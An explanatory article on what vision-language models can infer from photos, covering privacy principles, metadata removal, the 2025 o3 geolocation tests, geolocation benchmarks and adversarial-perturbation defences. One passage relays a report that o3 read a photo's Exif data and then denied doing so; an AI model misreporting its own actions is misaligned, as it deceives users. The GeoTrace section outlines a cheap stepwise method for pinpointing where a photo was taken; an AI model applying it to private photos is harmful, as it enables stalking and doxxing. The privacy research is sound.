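# Limiting what AI models can infer from photos and videos: privacy by design and data minimisation

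## How a model reads a photo, and what data minimisation asks

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rely on them when a user uploads a picture and asks what plant this is, what a letter means or what to cook tonight. The same ability lets a model use details nobody meant to share, such as a street sign, a uniform or a pill box on a shelf, to estimate where someone took a photo and draw conclusions about the people who live or work there.

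Engineers, companies and lawmakers have tried to limit such inference in several ways. Some methods change the file, by deleting its GPS coordinates or repainting part of the picture. Others control which companies receive the image, which questions an assistant will answer, or what a company may do with the images it holds. Most of these methods are based on data minimisation, the principle that an organisation may collect and process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. That principle is hard to apply to photographs, partly because of how the models work.

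### From file to answer

An image file holds a grid of colour values, called pixels, and metadata that the camera or phone writes when it takes the picture. Most devices follow a metadata standard called Exif. According to Dublin Core's *Exchangeable Image File Format*, an entry in a directory of metadata standards, Exif data include camera settings, date and time, GPS position and a small preview image.

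The model usually gets only the pixels. OpenAI tells developers that its models do not process file names or metadata, and the same is true of Claude, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. However, the file can still reach a company's server with its metadata intact, and an app can read the location coordinates and add them to the prompt as text.

Before a model receives a picture, software shrinks it if it exceeds a size limit, and these limits have loosened. A 12-megapixel phone photo measures 4,032 by 3,024 pixels. The default setting that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.4 reduces it to about a fifth of its pixels, while the default for GPT-6 Astra, released later, keeps all of them. Background lettering 20 pixels high in the original comes out about 9 pixels high with GPT-5.4 and stays at 20 with GPT-6 Astra. Shrinking used to remove some small clues by accident, but users can rely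 on that less and less.

The software then cuts the image into square patches, 32 pixels wide for OpenAI's recent models and 28 for Claude. The companies behind the largest assistants disclose little about the next step, but open models share a common design. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. An 896-by-896-pixel image yields 4,096 patches. The model averages neighbouring patches until 256 embeddings remain, then converts these into the format the language model uses for words.

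From that point, the language model processes picture and text in much the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the converted patches enter the language model's context just as word embeddings do. The model then writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the image, the prompt, the words so far and the parameters learned in training. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible text, calls this sequence of encoder, converter and language model the standard recipe.

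Models process video in the same way, frame by frame, but usually in less detail. By default, Google's Gemini 3 models use up to 70 embeddings for a video frame, compared with 1,120 for a still image. A video can make up for the lost detail by showing what people do and in what order. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and compared models' guesses about those people with the guesses of 60 human participants. The models did better on every attribute. People had already chosen to publish these videos, so private footage might reveal more, or different things.

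### Why finding a location needs no extra part

Earlier geolocation software was built only to locate photos. PlaNet, a 2016 system, learned from photos with known coordinates to sort new photos into cells on a world map. A general vision-language model has no separate module for geolocation. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists only three components: the encoder, the converter and the language model.

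The model's ability to infer location comes from its training data. The Qwen Team trained it on pictures of landmarks, plants, animals, food, vehicles and clothing, with captions that describe the surroundings and layout as well as the main object. The team also added tens of millions of images of text in dozens of languages. A collection like this, assembled for a shopping or translation assistant, also contains most of what a model needs to work out where a photo was taken, since a plant narrows down the climate and a script narrows down the country. Developers value this generality. Google's *Image understanding*, another developer guide, presents Gemini's ability to caption, classify and answer questions about images without a specialised model for each task as an advantage.

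There is direct evidence that embeddings contain location information. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) tested models that nobody had trained to geolocate. The researchers ran photos with known coordinates through each model, recorded the numbers that summarise the picture at each stage of processing, and fitted a weighted sum that turns them into latitude and longitude. Such a simple formula can work only if the location information is already in those numbers. For models trained on images and text together, the formula explained up to 80 per cent of the variation in coordinates for landmarks and street scenes, and more than 40 per cent on average for the larger models. For models trained on images alone, the average was mostly below 30 per cent. The formula worked worst on close-ups of objects and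 pictures of food.

A formula that explains 80 per cent of the variation still has typical errors nearly half as large as the spread of the coordinates, so it can identify a part of the world but not a street. The result also depends on the prompt. When the researchers added a prompt asking for coordinates, the figure for landmarks rose to 88 per cent in Qwen 2.5. Without one, the signal in Gemma 3 faded in the later stages of processing. Models can still locate many photos far more precisely than this formula does, without any metadata, because they can also read signs and reason from one clue to the next.

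Conclusions about people arise in the same way. *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark covering 36 privacy-related attributes, tested more than 50 models and traced the risk mainly to reasoning, which links clues within and across images, rather than to perception alone. There is therefore no separate component that engineers could remove to stop a model from profiling people. Locatelli and colleagues came closest to identifying one when they found that, in the Qwen models, a tenth of the numbers in an embedding gave 90 per cent of the formula's best performance. But numbers that help link a plant or a script to a place presumably also help the model name the plant and read the script.

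### What a person gives, what a viewer can see, and what follows from it

Someone might photograph their kitchen counter and ask an assistant for a recipe. The picture shows aubergines, a tin of tomatoes and a bag of gluten-free flour. It also shows a prescription, a letter from a primary school under a fridge magnet and, through the window, a church tower and a tram stop.

The user gives the photo and the question, and has probably given an e-mail address and a payment card earlier. Observed data are what a viewer can see in the photo, which includes the aubergines but also the name of the medicine, the school's crest and the shape of the tower. Inferred data require knowledge from outside the picture, for example that the medicine treats epilepsy, that the household includes a child of primary-school age, or that only one tram stop in the city has that tower behind it. The user typed none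 of this, and may not have noticed that the letter was in the frame.

An incidental inference is a conclusion about a person that someone can draw from an image but that isn't needed for the user's purpose in sharing it. When the user wants a recipe, the epilepsy, the child and the address are all incidental. Two plates on the table suggest dinner for two, which is also a conclusion about the household, but it isn't incidental because it helps set the quantities.

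Observing and inferring are hard to separate, and a model can draw inferences from an object without identifying it correctly. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, cut single objects out of photos, placed them on a grey background and asked two models which of eight kinds of scene each object came from. The models chose correctly in 59 and 53 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. When they misidentified the object, they still chose the right scene in 42 and 31 per cent of cases. A filter that looks for a list of sensitive objects may therefore miss clues that a model can use without recognising them.

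Inferred data can also be wrong. The prescription may belong to a guest, and a false belief about someone's health can do as much damage as a true one. Asking the model which clue it relied on is of limited help. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' explanations often failed to match the objects that affected the result. Mobile phones, for example, lowered accuracy even where the model cited them as important.

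### Who holds the image

How much the kitchen photo can reveal depends partly on who has it. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary by the other information it has, the tools it can use and what it wants to find out. The three main recipients of a photo differ in all of these respects.

The AI provider, which runs the model, receives the image together with the user's account and the earlier conversation, and often with other photos, since OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images in a single request and Anthropic up to 600. The app developer makes the software the user took or chose the picture with. That software may have access to the whole photo library, and it may forward images to an AI provider that the user has never heard of. Zhang and colleagues count app providers among the "semi-trusted" parties with a motive to build profiles. The third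 recipient is a stranger who found the photo online or got it from a friend of a friend. Strangers start with no account data, but they can use any model, including one that runs on their own computer, and they have made no promise to the person in the picture.

A measure that works against one of these can be useless against another. Running the model on the user's phone keeps the kitchen photo from the provider but gives no protection once the user posts it. An assistant that refuses to name the tram stop hinders a stranger who uses that assistant, but the provider still has the image and the stranger can try a different model.

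### The principles

Data minimisation means collecting and processing only the data an organisation needs for its stated purpose. Purpose limitation means not reusing that data for an incompatible purpose. Both principles have roots in the privacy guidelines adopted in 1980 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the European Union later made them law. Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a system and its default settings from the start. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy regulator in Ontario, developed the idea in the 1990s, and it appears in EU law as "data protection by design and by default".

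A designer can minimise the data a web form collects by leaving out the box for date of birth, but a photo has no separate fields to leave out. The aubergines and the prescription are in the same grid of pixels, so somebody has to decide which part of the image the purpose requires. This is feasible for the recipe. A crop of the counter would be enough, and Locatelli and colleagues rank pictures of food among the hardest to place on a map. It is much less clear what the purpose excludes when an assistant offers to help with anything, because the user's next question may well be about the prescription.

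A second difficulty is that minimisation works best when data are collected, but the provider produces inferred data afterwards, from an image it may have had good reason to receive. Protection then depends more on purpose limitation, and so on the provider's conduct, which the user cannot see.

### Counting clues

Removing the most obvious clue from a photo often achieves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a photo could come from any of 1,024 equally likely districts. Identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no answers, each halving the number of candidates, reduce 1,024 to 1. Now suppose the photo contains five independent clues, each of which rules out three quarters of the remaining districts and so provides 2 bits. Together they cut the number of candidates from 1,024 to 256, 64, 16, 4 and finally 1. If one clue is removed, the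 other four still narrow the choice to 4 districts.

If the user notices the tram stop and deletes it, four clues remain, which together provide 8 bits of information. The recipient then has four candidates instead of one, and the user's language setting or a second photo may be enough to identify the right one. The user would have to find and delete four of the five clues to leave 256 candidates.

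In a real photo, one legible street sign may supply all ten bits. Clues also overlap. The colour of the trams and the language of the posters may both point to the same city, so the second adds little. Overlap lowers the total information the clues give, but it also makes deletion less effective, because a recipient who loses one of two clues to the same place loses almost no information.

Privacy researchers have long known that details can identify someone in combination even when none does so alone. Tsaprazlis and colleagues recall the classic result that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87 per cent of the US population. In their own visual example, a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive device in the background identify the patient only in combination. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI*, an earlier paper by the same group (Tsaprazlis,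 Feng and colleagues, 2025), sorts what images reveal into categories, with prescriptions under medical data and home interiors under personal life. It deliberately leaves out combinations to keep the evaluation simple. A checklist of that kind would flag the prescription in the kitchen and might also flag the view from the window, but it would miss that the school letter and the tower, each fairly vague alone, together point to one address.

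### The privacy funnel

Information theory states the general problem exactly. Let X be the image, T what the task requires (here, the facts a recipe depends on) and S the sensitive attribute, such as the district or an illness. The user does not have to hand over X. Instead the user can release Z, which might be a crop, a blurred copy or a line of text listing the ingredients. The mutual information I(Z;S) is the average number of bits that Z supplies about S. In the counting example the full photo supplies 10 bits about the district, and the photo without the tram stop supplies 8. A good release keeps I(Z;T) high and I(Z;S) low:

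minimise I(Z;S), subject to I(Z;T) ≥ R,

where R is the least information that still gives a useful answer. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, named this problem the privacy funnel. In their version usefulness meant information about X as a whole; later work gives the task a variable of its own. They assumed that the party receiving the release is both its legitimate user and a possible adversary, which describes an AI provider well. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) contrasts this with ordinary secrecy, where the aim is to keep a message from wiretappers. Encrypting the upload defeats a wiretapper and leaves the funnel problem untouched, because the intended recipient decrypts the picture.

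Makhdoumi and colleagues also proved a bound that justifies minimising mutual information. Whatever an adversary wants to guess about S, and however the guesses are scored, seeing Z improves the expected score by at most 2√2 · L · √I(Z;S), where L is the largest possible score in absolute value and I(Z;S) is calculated with natural logarithms. Reducing the leak to zero therefore protects against every such adversary. But the square root makes the guarantee weak for small leaks. At I(Z;S) = 0.01, the bound still allows a gain of 28 per cent of L.

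A low average leak can also hide the full exposure of one household's location. For example, a tool might blank out the district in 999 of every 1,000 photos and miss it in one. With 1,024 equally likely districts, the average leak is only about a hundredth of a bit per photo, but the missed photo reveals that household's district in full.

For images, the funnel is more useful as a way of thinking than as a method to implement in software. Solving it requires the probabilities that connect X with S. Makhdoumi and colleagues tested their method on US census records, where each column has a limited set of values, but nobody has a comparable table for photographs. Someone must also name S in advance, and the list of things a photo might incidentally reveal is endless.

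*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) gives the condition under which a release can tell the recipient something about T and nothing about S. Roughly, it must be possible to shift the odds over possible images so that the odds for T change while those for S stay the same. The aubergines and the view from the window plausibly meet this condition. People cook aubergines in every district, so a list of vegetables can help someone plan dinner without revealing the address.

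The gluten-free flour does not. Let T be whether the recipe must avoid gluten and S whether someone in the household cannot eat it, and suppose for simplicity that the two always go together. Any release that gets the user a suitable recipe then discloses the dietary condition. The general rule takes one line to derive. What Z supplies about T cannot exceed what it supplies about T and S together, and that sum splits into the part about S and whatever uncertainty about T remains once S is known, written H(T|S):

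I(Z;T) ≤ I(Z;S) + H(T|S).

If S fully determines T, the last term is zero, and each bit of information that Z gives about T comes with at least one bit about S. Blurring, cropping or rewording cannot avoid this, because the inequality holds for every possible Z. If S only partly determines T, a release can at best supply the remaining information about T without revealing anything about S. Someone who asks how often to take their tablets may need to reveal the schedule but not the illness, provided that the schedule does not point to the illness. Someone who asks what the tablets are for cannot avoid revealing the illness, so protection has to come from the choice of recipient or from limits on what the recipient may do with the answer.

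## Removing metadata: the ChatGPT photo-location episode of 2025

The simplest way to limit what a photo reveals is to delete its metadata without changing the image. For years this was the standard advice for people who wanted to keep their address private, and it assumed that a stranger could learn little from the image itself. In April 2025, ChatGPT users found that OpenAI's newest model could often work out where a photo was taken without any metadata.

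### What the file holds besides the picture

Auth0, a software company, teaches programmers to use Exif data to tell whether two photos came from the same device, which was taken first and where the photographer stood. The location comes from the phone's GPS receiver, which is usually accurate to a few metres outdoors.

A photo file can hold metadata in other formats besides Exif. The news industry developed IPTC for captions, credits and place names, and Adobe developed XMP, which can hold copies of both Exif and IPTC data. Someone who edits one copy of a detail can easily leave a conflicting copy elsewhere, according to *What is Image Metadata?*, a glossary entry from the file-processing company Transloadit. A photographer who deletes the Exif coordinates may still publish the name of the village in a caption field. Camera makers also add blocks of data called MakerNotes, in undocumented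 formats of their own. Editing software may copy these blocks into a new file without being able to interpret them, according to Transloadit's *What is EXIF Metadata?*.

### Who deletes it, and what survives

The iPhone share menu and many Android gallery apps have an option to leave out a photo's location, but the sender has to remember to use it. Free software can also remove the location. CCI Wiki, a teaching site at the University of the Arts London, gives a one-line command that blanks a photo's GPS fields and keeps the other metadata, including the time. Taking a screenshot of the photo also works, because the phone or computer creates a new file without the coordinates.

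Large social networks such as Facebook and Instagram remove Exif data, including GPS coordinates, from the copies they show to other users. Other users therefore can't read the coordinates from the file, but the network receives the original and can keep them. E-mail usually delivers a photo with its Exif data intact.

Even careful deletion leaves some information behind. If an editing program crops a photo without updating the preview image in its Exif data, the preview still shows what the user cut away. Many phones name a file after the date and time it was created, and deleting the metadata does not change the name. Videos store their coordinates in a different part of the file from photos, so a tool built for photos may overlook them.

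Removing metadata does not remove information in the picture itself. Some dashboard cameras print coordinates onto every frame. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports readable GPS coordinates on 274 of 5,000 street-level photos from a public collection. Each camera sensor also responds to light slightly unevenly, in a pattern that stays much the same across photos. With enough sample photos from one camera, a forensic analyst can test whether another picture came from it. The pattern does not reveal a location, but it can link an anonymous photo to a named account.

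Deleting all of a photo's metadata can also remove evidence that the photo is genuine. Content Credentials are signed records of how an image came about, for instance with which camera or AI model, and software usually stores them in the file as metadata. A social network that strips the metadata from every upload therefore removes the labels from AI-generated pictures as well as the coordinates from family photos. Deleting only the coordinates normally invalidates the signature, because the signature also covers the rest of the file, including the coordinates. Software that supports the standard therefore has to sign the new version after removing them.

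### The photos that o3 located

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. Both could crop and enlarge parts of an image and search the web while working on an answer. Users soon used them to play a version of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a random Google Street View scene. Beebom's *ChatGPT Can Tell Your Location From Photos with Scary Accuracy* describes an early test by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Mollick removed the location data from a picture of a nondescript expressway, and o3 returned the correct coordinates.

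In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes uploading a photo taken from a bar terrace in El Granada, a small town in California. It showed a bit of road, a house and some hills. After almost seven minutes of cropping and enlarging the photo, o3 guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away, but its second choice was correct.

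Scott Alexander's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a stricter trial. Alexander took one scene from Street View and the rest from personal photos that had never been online, mirrored them all and re-saved screenshots to clear the metadata. o3 placed a picture of rocks and a home-made flag near Gorak Shep in Nepal, within a few kilometres of the true location. Its guess for a featureless plain was about 110 miles off. But it mistook a student room in California for one in Ohio, and placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest. When Alexander uploaded the full photo of the house behind that lawn, o3 chose a suburb in Minnesota.

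Readers then ran their own tests, which Alexander collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader tried ten photos, and o3 came within about 3 km on four of them. It missed the other six by between 230 and 10,500 km, mistaking central Illinois for Japan. Another reader uploaded a mountain landscape from Kyrgyzstan, and o3 guessed Colorado. A third found that o3 often placed Siberian streets thousands of kilometres away. The first reader noticed that the photos o3 located accurately were mostly of tourist destinations, which many people photograph, and Alexander thought this was the best rule of thumb for when o3 would succeed.

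Journalists had similar results in spring 2025, when the models could locate famous places much more easily than people's homes. In heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, o4-mini recognised a striking lake and mountain scene but gave the wrong place for an ordinary German residential street. When a TechRadar reporter uploaded a selfie with a blurred background, o3 could narrow the location only to midtown Manhattan.

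OpenAI responded in a press statement, which PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reproduces. The company described the new ability as useful in areas such as "identifying locations in emergency response". It said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals, and monitored for abuse. These measures did not clearly rule out locating a photo with nobody in it.

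### Whether hidden data explain the results

Some commenters suspected that o3 was reading metadata left in the photos or using information it had about the user. Developer guides from OpenAI and Anthropic indicate that their models do not read metadata, at least for images sent directly to the model, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* states the same for the app. Meta's developer guide does not address the question.

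An assistant can, however, read a photo's Exif data if it opens the original file with a programming tool. When o3 enlarged part of Willison's photo, it ran Python code that reported an image of 3,456 by 4,608 pixels. Under OpenAI's published resizing rules for o3, the model itself would have received 768 by 1,024 pixels, about a twentieth as many, so the code was evidently working on a much fuller copy of the file. Willison relays one report that o3 read a photo's Exif data and then denied it, although the step was visible in its displayed reasoning.

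Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, tested o3 with false coordinates in a photo's metadata. According to Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Patterson reminded o3 to read the metadata with Python. It found coordinates in suburban Bangkok but rejected them because the scene looked like a coffee-growing region in the Andes. This evidence is informal and more than a year and a half old, and OpenAI's pages on image inputs do not explain what its code tools can read, so the safe course is to delete metadata before uploading.

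Some apps deliberately add a photo's GPS coordinates to the prompt. *Image GPS Coordinates*, a plug-in by a developer called projectmoon, does this for Open WebUI, a chat interface that works with many models.

The second suspicion was partly right. Willison had switched off ChatGPT's memory because the model otherwise drew on earlier conversations, but he later found that o3 also had access to the user's approximate location. In his case this was Half Moon Bay, next to El Granada, which makes the correct second guess much less impressive. Google's Gemini app cited the user's location in its answer. Willison then tried screenshots of photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, thousands of miles away, and still got convincing answers. Account data can't explain those answers, but it shows another limit of removing a photo's metadata, because the provider may still know roughly where the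 user is.

### Measured accuracy

A handful of photos is too few to establish a success rate, and Patterson's match against o3 had only five rounds. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that the model named all five countries and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the correct location, but Alexander found that about half of the scenes contained signs with place names.

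Shi, Xiao and colleagues published a larger test, *Not Where You Think*, in October 2026. They collected 525 outdoor photos with known coordinates from six world regions, including 150 residential scenes. Software discarded images that resembled landmarks, and people then removed any remaining photo that directly gave away its location. The attacker in their scenario has only the picture, with no caption, account name or date, and can use a commercial model with web search.

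The GeoTrace method is a set of prompts that works in two stages. First, the model lists clues from 20 categories, such as road markings, plants and lettering, with a confidence score for each. It is not allowed to guess the location yet. It then uses the list and web searches to choose a country, a state or province, a city, a neighbourhood and finally a street, settling each level before moving to the next. Last, it checks that the levels are consistent with one another and with the coordinates, and it gives a coarser answer if the evidence does not support a precise one.

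In one photo taken from an upper-floor window in Austin, Texas, the model read the business names Sephora, Blue Nile and Pinstripes. None of these names includes a location, but the model identified a development in North Austin where all three had branches, then worked out which apartment building the photographer was in.

| Method and model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 2,500 km |
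|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, GPT-5-mini | 7.62% | 39.24% | 53.52% | 86.29% |
| Direct question with web search, GPT-5-mini | 11.05% | 37.52% | 53.90% | 83.43% |
| GeoTrace, GPT-5-mini | 16.95% | 48.38% | 66.86% | 87.05% |
| GeoTrace, Gemini-3-Flash | 25.71% | 58.48% | 78.86% | 94.86% |

When the same model followed the two stages, the share of images it located to within 1 km more than doubled, while its success rate at continental scale hardly changed. A test that simply asks "where is this?" can therefore understate what a patient stalker could find out by copying the prompts, which takes no expertise. GeoTrace cost less than 20 US cents an image with either model. With Gemini-3-Flash, its median error was about 9 km, but a few wildly wrong guesses raised the mean to 521 km.

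Shi and colleagues also looked at which clues the model cited when it was right. For photos placed within 1 km, 69 per cent of the explanations cited signs and 66 per cent cited small street fixtures. For photos placed only roughly, the model mostly cited the type of environment (80 per cent), plants and climate (75 per cent each). These percentages rest on the model's own explanations, which can be unreliable, but it makes sense that identifying a street takes smaller local details than identifying a region. A pine forest can cover half a country, while a shop sign may belong to a single street. GeoShift, the defence that Shi and colleagues propose, builds on the fact that a user can edit a sign in a holiday photo but can't easily remove the climate.

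*Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, reports another set of tests, from a project with three universities funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. It concludes that widely available models can locate personal photos after GPS data has been removed, and that most people do not know this. It lists covert surveillance and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) among the immediate risks. It also warns that social networks, the same companies that strip metadata for their users, could make money from locations they infer.

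### Why benchmark scores can mislead

Jiang and colleagues tested newer models in October and November 2026. On YFCC4k, a collection of 4,536 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24.34 per cent within 1 km of where they were taken and GPT-6.1-Sol placed 17.17 per cent. Jiang and colleagues asked a single direct question and used a collection that still contained landmarks, so although these figures are close to GeoTrace's, they don't show that progress has stalled.

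Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 348 of 5,000 street-level photos (6.96 per cent) from OpenStreetView-5M, the second collection in the study, within 1 km of their true location. But 274 of the 5,000 photos had coordinates printed on them, so the model may have located most of the 348 by reading those coordinates. When the researchers excluded the photos with printed coordinates, the model came within 100 metres on only 0.44 per cent of the rest.

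Jiang and colleagues' main finding concerns specialised geolocation systems, which learn from a large reference set of photos with known coordinates or search that set for similar images. In four of the five benchmarks they checked, between 56 and 98 per cent of the test photos came from people who also had photos in the reference set. One person's photos often share a camera, a style and a region, so a system can score well by matching the photographer and copying the location of another photo by that person. The researchers call this photographer leakage.

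To measure it, they removed the test photographers' photos from the reference data and compared the result with a control in which they removed the same number of photos at random. On OpenStreetView-5M, three specialised systems' accuracy at naming the right country fell by 27 to 39 percentage points, while random removal changed it by at most 1.24 points. On YFCC4k, a system called GeoRanker originally placed 32.65 per cent of photos within 1 km, partly because its database contained hundreds of the test photos. It scored 25.07 per cent in the control, which left those photos out, and 12.13 per cent without the test photographers' photos.

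General-purpose assistants don't search these reference sets, so their scores stayed the same and they moved to the top of the ranking. For a person whose photos are not in the database, Gemini-3.8-Flash is about twice as likely as GeoRanker to locate a photo to within 1 km, although the original table made GeoRanker look more dangerous.

An assistant might still have memorised public photos during training. That would also inflate GeoTrace's results, because many of its test photos came from Flickr collections. Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in the newer models. Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol placed only about half a per cent of the YFCC4k photos within 10 metres of their true location, compared with 14 per cent for a specialised system whose database included some of the test images. If the models had memorised the coordinates, they would probably have been that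 accurate more often.

Matching a photo to others from the same account can distort a benchmark, but it can also be a real method of attack. For 568 of the YFCC4k photos, the closest match in the database was another picture from the same account, and using that picture's location gave an answer correct to within 1 km in 78 per cent of cases. When the researchers allowed only matches from other people, the figure fell to 5 per cent. An app that holds somebody's whole photo library could presumably locate a photo stripped of its metadata in the same way, as long as other pictures from the same trip still have their coordinates.

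### What deletion achieves

Deleting metadata removes the most precise location data in most files and takes almost no effort. A phone's coordinates identify a spot a few metres across, whatever the photo shows, and any program can read them instantly. By comparison, GeoTrace with Gemini-3-Flash placed about three quarters of its photos more than 1 km from the right location. The student room and the lawn that o3 failed to locate would have been easy to find from their coordinates.

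Deleting location metadata also makes it more expensive to collect locations in bulk. One computer can read the coordinates stored in a million photos in very little time. At the prices Shi and colleagues report, running GeoTrace on the same photos would cost between $117,000 and $173,000, and many of the answers would be wrong. That may deter a company that wants to map millions of users, but probably not a stalker interested in one person, since each photo would cost only about 12 to 17 cents.

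The time of the photo is worth deleting too, partly because it helps with the location. The prompt that Alexander used, written by the journalist Kelsey Piper, includes a method for estimating latitude from shadows. When the sun stands due south at midday,

latitude = 90° − h + d,

where h is the sun's height above the horizon and d is its declination, the latitude at which it is directly overhead on that date. Over the year, d varies between about −23.4° and +23.4°. If a post casts a shadow exactly as long as the post is tall, h is 45° and the latitude is 45° + d. In late June that gives 68° north, the latitude of Narvik in Norway, and in late December 22° north, close to that of Mecca. A timestamp tells the recipient which of these is right and whether it was midday at all.

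Without the timestamp, a model has to guess the season from leaves, clothing and light. It may still be able to work out the location, since Wagen (2025) found in *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?* that o3 could almost always estimate the latitude of a screenshot to within a few degrees. But even a rough date can help. When Alexander uploaded a close-up of brown river water, o3 guessed the Ganges and listed the Mekong, the correct answer, fourth. After it was told that the photo dated from 2008, o3 put the Mekong first, though it still chose a point more than a thousand miles from the right one.

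## Invisible changes to pixels: GeoShield and later perturbation methods

Deleting metadata doesn't change the picture, which is all GeoTrace uses. An adversarial perturbation does change it. Software computes small changes to the pixel values that make a model misread the image but that people should not notice. Someone could treat a holiday photo this way before posting it, so that a stranger's AI model would name the wrong coast even though the beach looks the same to friends.

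### How software computes a perturbation

The calculation requires access to a model's inner workings, which companies do not provide for assistants such as ChatGPT. The defender therefore uses a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one. This is usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns images and captions into embeddings, and places a photo of a tram close to the words "a tram".

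The defender then defines a loss, a number that is high when the surrogate reads the photo correctly. A simple loss is the similarity between the altered photo's embedding and the original's. The gradient of the loss shows, for every colour value in the photo, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP^2-VL*, write the basic step as

x_{k+1} = Π(x_k − η · sign(g_k)).

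Here x_k is the photo after k steps, g_k is the gradient at that point, and η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each colour value, plus or minus one, and the minus sign moves the value in the direction that lowers the loss. Π then pulls back any value that is more than a set limit, ε, from the original or outside the valid range.

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit on the change to each value is 8, written 8/255. If a pixel's red value is 120 and the gradient there is positive, a step of size 1 lowers it to 119. The value stays between 112 and 128 however many steps follow.

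Such small changes have a large effect because they all shift the model's score in the same direction. If the score is a weighted sum of the colour values, with weights w_i, moving every value by ε in the right direction shifts the score by ε · Σ|w_i|. For a 12-megapixel photo, that sum has more than 36 million terms. With random noise, most of the individual shifts cancel out.

Finally, the effect has to transfer to the recipient's model, which is not guaranteed. Models that learned from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, so a photo that misleads several surrogates may also mislead a closed model. Protection depends entirely on this transfer, because the altered photo still contains the clues, and a person can read the street sign as easily as before. In privacy funnel terms, I(Z;S) hardly changes, and the photo is safe only as long as the recipient's model fails to use those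 clues.

### GeoShield's geographic loss

A perturbation that pushes the whole embedding away from the original can make a model misdescribe the beach as well as misplace it. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, tried to disturb only the geographic part. In their method, GPT-4o first describes the photo without mentioning place names, landmarks or other geographic clues. CLIP converts the description into an embedding, and the software subtracts this from the photo's embedding:

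z_geo ≈ z_photo − z_description.

The remainder should mainly represent geography. This estimate is crude because any caption also omits much that is unrelated to location. GPT-4o also names objects that could reveal the location, such as a TV tower. An object detector then finds them, and CLIP embeds each one separately.

The loss falls as the altered photo becomes less similar to z_geo and to the revealing objects, and more similar to the neutral description. GeoShield calculates it with three versions of CLIP at once, on random crops of the photo and on small patches, and takes 200 steps within a limit of 8/255. The subtraction contributes most, as GPT-4o's average error fell from 7,564 km to 4,481 km without it.

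GPT-4o placed 7.3 per cent of 1,602 Street View images within 1 km of their true location without GeoShield, and 1.1 per cent with it. The share within 200 km fell from 41.6 to 7.6 per cent. Claude 3.5 almost never came within 1 km. The protection transferred much less well to Gemini 2.5, which still placed 4.7 per cent within 1 km, down from 8.7, and 32.4 per cent within 200 km, down from 47.6. A later method that repaints clues did better than GeoShield in a direct comparison in *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026).

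The design also sends the unprotected photo to OpenAI, because GPT-4o writes the description. This defeats the purpose for a user who worries about AI providers. An open model on the user's own computer could presumably write the description instead.

### ReasonBreak and the chain of clues

Models such as o3 often narrow down a location in stages, from continent to country to neighbourhood. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* that this makes them brittle, because a mistake about one clue should spoil every later step. Their method, ReasonBreak, is designed to cause such mistakes.

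In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro first identified the geographic concepts in each photo, such as Gothic architecture, and marked where they appeared. The software then divided the photo into as many as 64 blocks and listed the concepts in each. For each block, it searched a bank of embeddings of real images and picked the one least similar to all the concepts in that block. A trained network turned that embedding into a perturbation.

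The researchers tested ReasonBreak against seven models on DoxBench, a collection of 500 photos with known coordinates. They counted how many correct answers the perturbation eliminated, so a model's ordinary mistakes did not inflate the result. On average, correct answers at the level of a census tract, roughly a neighbourhood, fell by 33.8 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent for the best rival method. About two thirds of the correct answers remained, even though ReasonBreak allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255, twice GeoShield's limit.

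The results only partly support the theory of a collapsing chain. The perturbation eliminated 32.9 per cent of GPT-5's correct neighbourhood answers but only 8 per cent of its correct state answers. If early mistakes had spread through the reasoning, more of the state answers should have been wrong too. It is more likely that the perturbation obscured fine detail but left the many overlapping clues to the state usable. On one open model, a version of the method that ignored the concepts still eliminated 26.7 per cent of correct neighbourhood answers, compared with 33.3 per cent for the full method.

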